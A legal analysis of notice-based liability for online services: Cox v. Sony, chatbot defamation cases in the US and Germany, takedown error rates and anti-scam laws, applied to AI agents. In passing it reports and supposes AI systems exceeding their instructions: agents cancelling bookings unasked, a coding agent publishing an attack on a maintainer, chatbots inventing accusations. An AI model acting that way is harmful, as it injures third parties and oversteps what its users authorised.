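The record labels hired a company to watch file-sharing networks and report the internet addresses of people sharing songs. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, Cox received at least 163,148 notices in 2013 and 2014. It had a 13-strike policy that started with polite warnings and ended with termination. But according to Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, Cox limited the policy's effect by accepting no more than 600 notices a day from the labels' trade association, capping the number of customers it would suspend, and restarting the count at zero for anyone whose account it had closed and then reopened.

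Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement in those two years, or about one for every 5,100 notices. Ochoa notes that Cox cut off hundreds of thousands over the same period for not paying their bills.

Cox had some reason for caution. Many notices could concern the same account, and a notice is an untested accusation. Morrison Foerster adds that a provider can trace an address to an account but cannot tell who downloaded the song, so a termination may cut off a whole family. Still, Cox's internal emails make it hard to believe that fairness to customers was its main concern. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, quoted one in 2018 in which a manager told staff that they could reactivate a customer after a termination, because the termination itself had fulfilled Cox's obligation. Cox thought this met the safe harbour's requirements on paper, but the infringement could continue.

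In that 2018 case, brought by a music publisher, the Fourth Circuit ruled that Cox had lost the safe harbour because it had not reasonably implemented its policy. That left Cox exposed when Sony and other labels sued later that year, though they still had to prove secondary liability.

At first they won $1 billion, with a jury awarding slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 songs and recordings. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit rejected the jury's finding that Cox was vicariously liable. Vicarious liability requires a direct profit from the infringement, and subscribers paid the same flat fee whether they pirated music or not. The court upheld the finding of contributory infringement because Cox had traced repeat infringement to specific customers and kept serving them to avoid losing revenue. It ordered a new trial on damages.

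### Why knowledge is no longer enough

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a provider is liable for a customer's infringement only if it intended people to use its service for that purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) sets out the only two ways to prove this intent:

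- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement. Grokster, a file-sharing company that lost in the Supreme Court in 2005, had marketed its software to former users of Napster, an earlier service known for pirated music.
- **A tailored service.** The service has no substantial lawful use. Sony had won a case on this point in 1984, because people could use its video recorders lawfully, for instance to watch a programme later.

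Cox did not encourage piracy, and internet access has many lawful uses. The labels therefore lost, even though Cox had kept serving customers it had good reason to think would infringe again.

For more than 50 years, appeals courts had used a broader test, under which anyone who knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it was liable. A notice was powerful evidence under that test because it gave the provider knowledge, and continuing to serve the customer could count as the contribution. A notice proves very little under the new test, because Cox's internet service still had lawful uses however many complaints Cox received, and ignoring a complaint is not the same as encouraging piracy.

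Ochoa objects that the Court treated a service like a product. Sony could not know which buyers would misuse their video recorders and had no contact with them after the sale. Cox had a continuing relationship with each customer and could end it when it learned what the customer was doing. The objection applies more strongly to an AI agent that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can change what the agent does as well as close the account.

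The labels also argued that Congress would not have given internet providers a safe harbour unless they could otherwise be liable. The Court replied that the DMCA creates only defences. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept open a claim for aiding and abetting. Under such a claim, a court can sometimes infer intent from what a company knew. She warned that internet providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability", whatever they know and however they respond. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026) quotes her as writing that the majority "dismantles" the incentives Congress had created.

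A rough calculation supports her. Suppose a subscriber pays $700 a year (an invented figure) and shares one song. The provider loses $700 if it disconnects the subscriber, but about $100,000 if it doesn't and a court later holds it liable at the jury's rate. Disconnecting therefore makes financial sense if the chance of having to pay is above 0.7%. Before the ruling, a provider that had lost its safe harbour might well have put the chance higher than that. An ordinary internet provider can now treat it as close to zero, so it hardly needs the safe harbour.

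### What has happened since the ruling

Van der Sar, in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels’ ‘Last’ Piracy Liability Lawsuit*, reports that the labels dropped their cases against Verizon and Altice within weeks. Film companies dropped a case against another provider, RCN, and a similar one against WideOpenWest ended a month later. The labels have also offered to drop a $46.8 million case against Grande, RCN's sister company, but Grande wants a formal win. RCN has asked a court to dismiss the labels' remaining suit against it, which RCN calls the last of its kind.

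It is less clear whether companies have stopped acting on notices, and there seem to be no public figures yet. Lawyers disagree about what to expect. The Mass Law Blog argues that copyright owners have lost the "stick" behind the whole system, including takedown. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most providers will keep following the DMCA for extra protection. Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, denies that the ruling tells internet providers to ignore infringement.

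The first two predictions may both be right, but about different companies. A video site stores and displays the files itself, so copyright owners can still try to hold it directly liable, and they may also have a vicarious claim if it earns money from particular infringing videos. The site loses little by removing a video and still benefits from a safe harbour against those claims. An internet provider faces much less risk of either claim and loses a paying customer each time it closes an account, so if compliance falls, it will probably fall first among internet providers.

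Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, told a Senate subcommittee in May that the ruling had "altered the incentives for online service providers to take steps to curb infringement", according to Complete Music Update's *This may be the "moment" to rewrite copyright law* (2026). She suggested that Congress might write contributory infringement into the Copyright Act. The Congressional Research Service mentions another option, making some of the DMCA's conditions mandatory, which would turn part of the safe harbour into a notice duty.

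The bills that have attracted the most attention, related proposals in the House and Senate, would instead let courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites (Law360, *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*). *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (2026) supports "no-fault" orders of this kind, under which a court need not decide whether the provider is liable and the provider does not risk damages. Perlmutter would limit them to foreign sites devoted mainly to infringement and have judges weigh the interests on both sides.

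A similar order could help with agents. If an agent kept getting into a clinic's booking system, a court could order the developer to block it from that system without first holding a trial about the developer's testing. The order would protect the clinic, but the clinic would have to wait for a judge and would get no money for the harm already done. Blocking orders also don't restore liability for companies that ignore notices.

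### How many notices are wrong

Companies that act on every notice will sometimes act on bad ones. The most detailed evidence is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, a 2016 study by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield. They interviewed and surveyed service providers and copyright owners, and examined notices. Their main sample was 1,826 requests drawn at random from more than 108 million that companies sent over six months in 2013. Nearly all of the 108 million went to Google's web search, and most were sent through automated systems.

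In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the material targeted for removal plainly did not match the work it had allegedly copied. If the sample was representative, senders made about 4.5 million such requests in six months. The researchers also found that 28.4% of the requests raised clear questions about their validity, for example because the sender had not identified the material properly or the material might have been fair use. These requests were not necessarily false, so 28.4% is not an error rate.

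In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, where individuals and small businesses sent more of the notices, a higher share, about 70%, raised serious questions. One person had sent more than half of the requests in the sample, and without that person the figure was 36.8%. A single determined complainant can evidently distort a notice system, even without lying. The interviews also suggested that fear of liability led some hosts to remove material they had doubts about, and that users rarely sent counter-notices.

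The samples are old and come from one company, but newer figures also suggest that it matters who can send a notice. In its first copyright transparency report, covering the first half of 2021, YouTube judged that more than 8% of the videos reported through its public web form were targets of abusive requests. The rate was far lower for the tools it reserves for approved users.

In March 2026, an abusive copyright notice removed a Press Gazette investigation from Google's search results within days, according to Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story*. The trade publication had investigated Clickout Media, a company that bought respected news sites and filled them with gambling links and AI-written articles. The sender, who has not been identified, claimed that the investigation copied, word for word, an unrelated article in The Verge. A second complaint removed another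 site's follow-up story. Google had restored the Press Gazette article by 31 March, but by then most people who would have looked for it had probably already done so.

Techdirt blames wrongful removals on companies' incentives. A company that leaves infringing material up may owe damages, up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement under the Copyright Act, while a company that removes lawful material by mistake usually owes nothing. *Cox* reduces the risk of damages for many services. This makes it easier for them to ignore honest complaints and to resist dishonest ones, so it may also lead to fewer wrongful removals.

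Congress may be learning from this history. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* reports that the 2026 version of the bill, which covers unauthorised digital replicas of people, adds a counter-notice modelled on the DMCA's, after critics complained that earlier drafts gave users no formal way to contest a removal.

A false notice about an agent could do more damage than one that removes a single article. If a rival reported that a travel company's booking agent was cancelling strangers' reservations, and the developer switched the agent off for the two weeks or so that a DMCA counter-notice takes, the travel company might lose much of its business. A better rule would have the developer restrict only the function named in the complaint while it checked the logs. Google's reviewers could have compared the Press Gazette article with the one in The Verge in a few seconds. An agent's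 logs take longer to read, but the developer can use them to check whether the reported cancellations happened.

### Whose act is it?

Cox's customers chose to share songs over the connection it supplied, but an AI agent may do something that its user never chose. The difference matters because *Cox* limits a company's liability only for what other people do. A company that infringes copyright itself is strictly liable, so it owes damages even if it had no notice and did not know that it was copying anything protected.

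Courts have not drawn this line consistently for automated services. In 2008 the Second Circuit held that customers of the cable company Cablevision made the copies when they recorded programmes on its remote servers, because they had pressed the button. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that Aereo, which streamed broadcast television to subscribers through small antennas, itself performed the programmes, although subscribers chose what to watch. More recently, a federal judge in Ohio considered Amazon's Merch on Demand, which prints designs uploaded by others. IPWatchdog's *Posts in Copyright* reports that the judge dismissed a clothing company's contributory claim but sent its direct and vicarious claims to trial.

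If a user tells an agent to download a pirated film, the infringement is probably the user's. After *Cox*, the developer of a general-purpose agent would have a good defence even if it had received several notices about that user. Now suppose the user asks for a poster for a village fair, and the agent copies a photographer's picture from a website. The user did not choose the picture and may not know where it came from. If a court treats the copying as the developer's own act, the photographer can recover for the first harm even if she sent no notice. If the court treats it as the user's act, the user may be strictly liable for the agent's choice, while the developer probably owes nothing.

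The second result is quite possible. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeals court concluded that the user, not the company behind the shopping agent, had accessed Amazon's computers. The ruling was on hacking law, but a developer could make a similar argument about copying. The argument is weaker when the agent departs from its instructions, because the user did not ask for the act in any ordinary sense.

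Vicarious liability might fill part of the gap, since it does not require knowledge or intent. It applies to a company that could have supervised the infringer and profited directly from the infringement. A developer can usually supervise an agent's work much more closely than Cox could supervise its customers' downloads. Whether the developer profits directly would depend partly on how it charges. Under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, a flat monthly subscription fee is not a direct profit from infringement. A commission on each sale might be, for instance if an agent running a user's online shop sold pirated prints.

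*Cox* is a copyright decision, and it does not stop the gym customer from suing for negligence. But Ochoa expects defendants in trademark cases to rely on it, and the Supreme Court had already taken a similar view outside intellectual property. In 2023 the Court held that Twitter had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by letting the group's supporters use its service. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI agents and treat an agent's acts as its user's, Congress would probably have to impose a notice duty to make developers answer complaints.

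## Whose statement is it? Defamation law and chatbots

In defamation lawsuits, courts have already had to decide whether a chatbot's answer is the company's own statement. Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and libel is its written form. When liability begins depends on the defendant's role. A newspaper is a publisher that chooses and edits its words, so it can be liable for a libel from the first copy it sells. A bookshop is a distributor, so it is liable only once it knows or has reason to know about a libel, for instance because someone has complained.

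In the United States, even a publisher is usually liable only if it was at fault. A public figure has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, which courts call "actual malice". A private person usually has to prove only negligence.

### CompuServe, Prodigy and Section 230

The two roles became harder to tell apart when companies began to carry other people's messages online. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a newsletter had allegedly called a rival business a scam. An outside firm put the newsletter online, and CompuServe had no chance to read it first. The court compared CompuServe to a library or a newsstand, and CompuServe won because it did not know about the alleged libel.

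*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* began when an anonymous Prodigy user accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of fraud in a share offering. Prodigy had content guidelines, software that screened posts for offensive words, and board leaders who could delete posts. It lost in 1995, when a New York judge ruled that this editorial control made it a publisher. Stratton Oakmont's founder, Jordan Belfort, later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so if Prodigy had deleted the post on request, investors would have lost a useful warning.

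Congress overturned the Prodigy ruling in 1996 with Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A separate provision protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. But Congress did not mention distributors, so it was unclear whether a service that ignored a complaint could still be liable.

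*Zeran v. AOL* answered that question. Soon after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone posted ads on AOL for T-shirts joking about the attack, listing Kenneth Zeran's phone number as the contact. Zeran had nothing to do with them. He complained to AOL, which removed the first post, but more appeared. At one point he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He argued that AOL was at least a distributor that knew about the posts.

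In 1997 the Fourth Circuit ruled for AOL. It treated distributor liability as a form of publisher liability, so Section 230 barred both. The judges also reasoned that if notice created liability, a service would have to investigate each complaint quickly, make a legal judgment and decide whether to risk leaving the post up. Because it could be liable for keeping a post but not for deleting one, it would tend to delete whatever anyone complained about. The judges added that a service would have less reason to check posts itself, because anything it found would count as knowledge.

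A host can have a strong incentive to delete a post after a complaint. Suppose the post earns the host one cent and losing a lawsuit would cost $50,000. Deleting the post makes financial sense whenever the chance of losing is above one in five million, and investigating the complaint would cost far more than the post is worth.

This protection can leave victims without compensation. AOL owed Zeran nothing, and he could not identify who had written the posts. American courts have generally followed the decision, although Justice Clarence Thomas questioned its reading of the statute in 2020.

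### How England kept notice liability

In January 1997 someone posing as Laurence Godfrey, a physics lecturer, posted an obscene message to an online discussion group. Godfrey faxed Demon Internet, a British provider that stored the group's messages, and asked it to delete this one. Demon left the message up for about ten more days, until it expired automatically. In *Godfrey v. Demon Internet* (1999), a High Court judge held that Demon lost its statutory defence once it received the fax. Godfrey claimed damages only for the period after his notice. Demon settled for £15,000 plus legal costs of more than £200,000.

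Parliament later tried to reduce the pressure on hosts. Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 gives a website operator a defence if it did not post the statement itself. If the victim cannot identify the poster well enough to sue, the operator has to follow a procedure to keep that defence:

1. The victim sends a notice that identifies the statement and explains why it is defamatory and what is wrong with it.
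2. The operator forwards the complaint to the poster within 48 hours, not counting weekends and public holidays.
3. The poster has five days to reply. If no reply comes, the operator removes the statement within another 48 hours.
4. A poster who wants the statement to stay up must give the operator a name and postal address. The operator passes these on only if the poster agrees. Otherwise the victim has to ask a court to order disclosure.

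The operator does not have to judge whether the statement is true, so it avoids the investigation that worried the judges in *Zeran*. The rules also include a limited form of stay-down. If the same poster reposts the statement after two removals, the operator must delete it on the next complaint without consulting the poster.

Evidence from before 2013 suggests that over-removal was a problem. In 2002 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, found that defamation law put internet providers under some pressure to remove material without considering whether it was true or in the public interest. In 2004 Christian Ahlert, Chris Marsden and Chester Yung described an experiment in which they posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, long out of copyright, and then made a copyright complaint on behalf of an invented heritage foundation. The British host removed the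 page, while the American host asked for more details. In a 2011 test in India, Rishabh Dara sent various flawed complaints to seven companies, and six removed more than the law required.

These tests were small, and most of the complaints were not about defamation. There seems to be no public count of what hosts have removed under section 5, so it is hard to tell whether the procedure has helped.

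### The American chatbot cases

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. The summary falsely stated that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl checked the claim, concluded that it was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI without first asking for a correction.

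In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) quotes the judge as holding that a statement is not defamatory if its reader "does not subjectively believe it to be factual". The judge also found that Walters had proved neither fault nor harm. OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes was not enough to prove fault. A complaint would have given OpenAI knowledge of this particular mistake, but Walters would still have had to show that somebody believed it.

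Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has better evidence of harm. Customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google's search results that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the firm for misleading buyers and that it had agreed to a settlement. Google's AI model, Gemini, had generated the claim, and no such lawsuit existed. The search box also suggested a settlement when the company's executives typed in its name. As a private company, Wolf River only has to prove negligence, according to UK Human Rights Blog. Google told the *New York Times* that it acted quickly to fix the problem once it found out. A quick fix would limit later harm, but it would not rebut a claim that Google was careless before anyone complained. No court had ruled on Google's liability as of November 2025.

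Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot falsely stated that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to his complaint, he notified Meta in August 2024, and the company stopped the chatbot from answering written questions about him. The voice version later repeated the accusation. Volokh expects blocking systems to miss some repetitions like this one. Meta settled in August 2025, before any ruling on liability, and Starbuck became an adviser to the company on political bias.

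He then sued Google in October 2025. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), he alleges that its chatbot Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. Starbuck says he complained to Google before suing. Google says it dealt with most of these errors in 2023, and that a creative user can get any chatbot to produce something misleading.

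On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge let the case continue. She relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. One of them concerns Starbuck's claim that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, for which he cites the chatbot's answers. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes this as a theory for proving actual malice. The judge called it sensational but would not reject it before Google had disclosed any evidence. The answers of a chatbot that invents accusations are weak evidence of how it was designed. If Google received specific complaints and ignored them, that would be much stronger evidence of actual malice.

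Two practising lawyers make a similar point in Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025). They expect courts to treat inaction after a notice as evidence of reckless disregard, and they advise companies to set up a rapid process for investigating complaints. They note that most of these lawsuits have ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement, so courts have still issued few substantive rulings.

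When companies do respond, they sometimes block too much. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over ChatGPT's false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. The block also affected anyone else called Brian Hood. A year later, Google withdrew its Gemma model from a tool for developers after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. These measures don't remove any human author's post, but they block accurate answers as well as false ones.

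### The German rulings on Google

German courts have gone further in treating AI answers as the company's own statements. The leading decision came from a Munich court on 28 May 2026. Two related publishing companies sued over Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. When someone searched for the name of the publishers' online shop and the German word for "scam", the overview answered "yes" and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. The system had mixed in information about other businesses. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding "scam" to the search.

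The judgment, LG München I (2026), records how Google handled the complaint. The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers used its online form. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious firms.

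German law distinguishes those who infringe directly from those who contribute to someone else's infringement. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that a search engine that only lists links is an indirect infringer and has to act only after notice of an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google to be a direct infringer because the overview used its own wording and structure, none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other businesses, and only Google controlled the algorithms. The judges also wanted victims to have a remedy. The publishers could not sue the linked websites over an accusation those sites had never made, and if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a falsehood that took some effort to check.

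The ruling weakens the notice requirement less than much of the commentary implies. The judges accepted that Google should perhaps have to check a statement only after a complaint, but they did not have to decide the point because the publishers had complained both by email and through the form. The court also awarded the publishers no damages for the first harm. It ordered Google to stop repeating the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. A German court can order this without finding fault, but damages for defamation generally require intent or negligence.

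The order goes beyond takedown and in effect gives Google a duty of "stay-down", meaning it must also keep the text from reappearing. Google argued that the offending text had already disappeared. The court replied that the algorithms might produce it again and that Google had not given a binding promise, backed by a penalty, to prevent this.

Google plans to appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). Germany's Federal Court of Justice may address the issue in another case, from Hamm, where the lower court based a similar duty on unfair-competition law.

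On 24 September 2026 a court in Aachen applied the Munich reasoning to AI Mode, a Google feature that answers searches with longer AI-written text. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case. A doctor found that AI Mode answered searches for his name with a criminal conviction and several employment disputes that belonged to another former professor. He wrote to Google on 28 August, the day he learned of this, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September also failed. Less than four weeks after the first complaint, the court ordered Google to stop.

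The Aachen judges remarked that Google would have discovered the mistake if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. This weakens one of the arguments in *Zeran*. A host in the 1990s had no easy way to investigate a stranger's post, but an AI company can compare an answer with the sources behind it. This check works well if the system has confused two people or invented a fact, but less well if a real source makes the accusation and the victim denies it.

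### Publisher or intermediary?

If a chatbot's answer is the company's own statement, a victim can sue without complaining first, though a complaint still helps prove fault. In a review for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, John Goldberg agrees with Volokh that a public figure could probably prove actual malice if the company ignored compelling evidence, and that a private person might win without sending any notice.

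So for public figures, treating the company as a publisher may produce almost the same results as a notice rule, because few of them could prove the company knew a statement was false unless they had notified it. The choice between the two rules matters much more to a business like Wolf River, whose customers had left before it knew why.

Companies can argue that they are intermediaries because their answers come from other people's material. Google pointed out in Munich that the publishers had many bad reviews online. If the overview had accurately reported those reviews, Google's argument would have been stronger, and the publishers could have pursued the reviewers. But the reviews complained about poor service and unfulfilled orders and did not accuse the publishers of tricking people into subscriptions.

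Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) argue in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that protection under Section 230 depends on details of a system's design, such as whether it extracts quotations or composes new text. They oppose blanket immunity but also warn against broad liability, and they want courts to consider which designs a rule would encourage. If the law protected quotation but not paraphrase, for example, companies would have a reason to build systems that quote.

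The company might also be treated as an intermediary because the user wrote the prompt. This argument is good if the user supplies the lie, for instance by telling a chatbot to write that a neighbour is a thief. But it fits the decided cases badly, because Riehl asked for a summary of a real lawsuit, and the Munich searchers could have accepted a word that Google suggested.

Courts have also disagreed about warnings. The Georgia judge counted ChatGPT's disclaimers in OpenAI's favour. Google told the Munich court that users know they should not trust AI answers blindly, but the judges saw no reason why a reader would check an answer that looked complete. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check its answers. The results differ partly because Riehl doubted what he read and Google's overviews carried no visible warning.

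The best practical argument for a notice rule is the volume of errors. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) cites tests in which about 10% of AI Overviews contained mistakes. He calculates that with more than five trillion Google searches a year, this would mean 16,000 faulty summaries a second. The number of defamatory summaries must be lower, because not every search produces an overview and most mistakes defame nobody. Even so, no staff could review every overview in advance. Techdirt suggests that Google could respond to liability by withdrawing overviews from Germany, but that a chatbot company would have no other service to fall back on. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI search impossible, but the judges found that it had offered no evidence.

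The English procedure would be little help to a chatbot company. Section 5 protects only an operator that did not post the statement, and a chatbot's invention has no human author who could receive the complaint. The company might instead cite a 2009 High Court decision that Google was not the publisher of its automatically generated search snippets, even after a complaint, but those snippets reproduced words from other websites, unlike a chatbot's invention. No British court had ruled on defamation by AI as of November 2025.

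### When an agent does the speaking or acting

The same distinction applies to an agent that sends messages. If a landlord tells an agent to email every tenant that Ms Patel in flat 4 steals parcels, the accusation is the landlord's, and the company behind the agent resembles a phone carrier. Now suppose the landlord asks the agent to find out why parcels are disappearing and keep the tenants informed. The agent mixes up two flats and tells everyone that Ms Patel is the thief. No person made that accusation, so it makes little sense to treat the company as an intermediary passing on someone else's statement. The case of the coding agent that published an attack on a software maintainer is similar, since its operator had reportedly asked only for bug reports and a blog.

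Actions fit this pattern too. Bird asked whether his agent could improve his place on the waitlist, and the agent added the cancellation. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a company that introduces such a system and controls its algorithms should be responsible for what the system adds. Google did both, but an agent's deployer may introduce the system while its developer controls the model.

Schneier would hold the deployer responsible, as if the agent were an employee. He cites a 2024 Canadian decision that made Air Canada honour a discount its chatbot had promised. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own promise. American courts might not go as far with agents that work for consumers, since the appeals court viewed Perplexity's user as the one who accessed Amazon.

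Even if the act is the company's own, a court has to choose between strict liability and negligence. The fear of over-removal is a weaker reason to limit liability for actions than for speech. If a developer responds to a mistaken complaint by making its agent ask before it cancels bookings, users lose some convenience, but no one is kept from speaking. If the agent writes and publishes, though, a false complaint could still lead the developer to suppress a true statement.

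## Does action come soon enough? Scams and intimate images

A notice rule is worth little if most of the harm happens before the company acts on a complaint. The best measurements of this timing come from phishing, in which criminals copy the website of a bank or shop to trick people into typing in their passwords.

### How long phishing sites last

Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, checked 1,695 ordinary phishing sites twice an hour in early 2007. The median site lasted 20 hours after someone reported it. A few lasted for weeks, which raised the average to 62 hours.

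They also used the logs of some sites to roughly estimate the number of victims. A site that disappeared within a day of the first report had about 18 victims, and each further day added about 8. A site that lasted for the average time therefore had about 30. Removing it within a day would have spared 12 of them but not the other 18.

The harm comes early. *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites* (Moore, Clayton and Stern) found that criminals send most of the emails advertising a phishing site around the time it appears. A victim needs only a minute or two to type in a password, and the criminals can use or sell it long after the site has gone. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of attacks on PayPal customers, in which an average of 21 hours passed between the first victim's visit and the last. A company with a 48-hour deadline could therefore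 meet it and still act after the attack was over.

Phishing sites now tend to disappear sooner. Lee and colleagues tracked 286,237 phishing addresses for five months and found a median life of about 5.5 hours after detection. The average was 54 hours, close to the 2007 figure, though the two studies used different methods. A short life also doesn't prove that enforcement was fast. Fake US Postal Service sites had a median life of under two hours, and the researchers suspect that the criminals planned quick attacks.

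These clocks start only when somebody detects the site. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports that when criminals registered a web address themselves, a median of 16 days passed before it appeared on a list of known phishing sites. Some of those addresses may have been idle for most of that time, but others were probably collecting passwords.

### Who complains, and what the company repairs

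*The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) examined phishing sites that imitated one large online retailer's brands in January 2008. On free web hosts, the sites that the retailer knew about lasted 4.3 hours on average, while the ones it had missed lasted almost 115 hours. The missed sites may have been harder to spot, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The hosts mostly complied with the retailer's requests, even though no law specified how they should respond or penalized them for ignoring one.

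Websites came down faster when somebody with a strong motive kept asking for their removal. Sites that recruited people to launder the stolen money lasted 308 hours on average, because the banks did not pursue them. Sites with images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal almost everywhere, lasted about a month. Moore and Clayton concluded that the incentives of whoever asks for removal affect its speed more than anything else, including the legal penalties.

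A notice rule would serve the victims of AI agents less well than it serves large banks. A bank can pay people to look for fake sites all day, but a patient whose appointment disappears will complain at most once. A notice rule for agents would probably work best where an organisation receives many of the complaints, as a card company or a hospital chain might.

A single notice may also add little if companies are already looking for the problem. *INFERMAL* (2025) reported 768 phishing addresses to the registrars that had sold them. Those addresses stayed up for an average of 70 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for addresses it had not reported. The paper suggests that registrars may already have been getting the same information from lists of abusive sites or from other people's complaints.

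Even quick removals often didn't last. In 2007 and 2008, about 22% of the hacked computers that had hosted phishing pages were hacked again within 24 weeks, often because the owner had deleted the page without fixing the security hole. Free web hosts didn't check whether a seemingly new customer was uploading a page they had already removed, and registrars kept selling web addresses to buyers who used the same methods.

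### How governments have tried to speed things up

Newer scam laws vary in how much they depend on a notice.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Cost of failing | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: police directions to remove content | Police suspect a scam | Platforms generally act within 24 hours | Criminal offence | Platforms have acted on every direction |
| Singapore: preventive directives | Police decide a platform needs new safeguards | Six days for the first directive | Fine of up to S$1 million, rising to S$10 million | Targeted scams fell, then moved to other victims of impersonation |
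| Australia: Scams Prevention Framework | General duty to prevent scams, and a duty to disrupt those a company has reason to suspect | Reasonable steps, no fixed number of hours | Penalties of A$52.7 million or more, plus compensation | None published yet |
| EU: new payment rules | Someone tells a platform about fraudulent content | Removal after notice | Repaying the bank that refunded the victim | Rules not yet in use |
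| UK: mandatory refunds | A customer loses money to a scam | Usually five business days | The refund itself | Losses down about 21% |

Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act, in force since February 2024, in effect makes the police the motivated complainant. They can direct a platform to remove an account or advertisement if they suspect somebody is using it to prepare a scam, so they do not have to wait for a victim. Chua (2026) reports in *Over 9 in 10 pieces of criminal cybercontent taken down were scams* that platforms have acted on all of these directions.

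However, each direction covers only particular content. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the police disrupted about 2,000 Facebook advertisements and accounts impersonating senior officials, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025). New ones kept appearing, so in September 2025 the police ordered Meta to change its system by using more facial recognition and giving priority to reports from Singapore.

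Scams that impersonated the officials on the police's list became less common, but scammers began impersonating people who were not on it. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026) describes a second police directive, issued in January 2026, which covers other office-holders, people at high risk of impersonation and, by June, notable Facebook users in general. An order about an AI agent could fail in the same way. If a regulator told a developer to stop its agent from cancelling appointments at one hospital, the agent might still cancel them at others.

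Singapore has since moved further towards prevention. New codes of practice require Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to check advertisers against government records before letting them publish anything, and to block an advertisement if there is reason to suspect a scam. Rajah & Tann Asia's *SPF Issues New and Enhanced Codes of Practice* gives the deadline as 31 January 2027. Parliament passed the higher penalties on 9 September 2026 (Sun, 2026, *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*). The same law lets the police have an account disabled before anyone has used it in a scam, for up to 30 days, though the account holder can appeal (Goh, 2026, *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*).

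Reported scams in Singapore fell from 51,501 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), they fell by another 14.4% in the first half of 2026 from the same period a year earlier. Cases that began on Facebook fell by 35.9%, while those on Carousell, an online marketplace, rose by 17.1%. The police also credit arrests, bank safeguards and public education, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the rules for platforms.

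The police brief also describes a trial in which the police gave several banks the details of known scam accounts. For every account on the list, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported. This suggests a better use for notices. A developer could treat a complaint about an agent as a lead and search its logs for other victims.

### Australia and the European Union

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework became law in February 2025. It is meant for banks, phone companies and some digital platforms, but its duties apply to an industry only once the government designates it. Companies must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and victims can seek compensation from a company that breaks the rules. The duty to disrupt begins when a company has reasonable grounds to suspect a scam, which is a form of constructive knowledge. The framework is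 therefore closer to negligence than to a notice rule.

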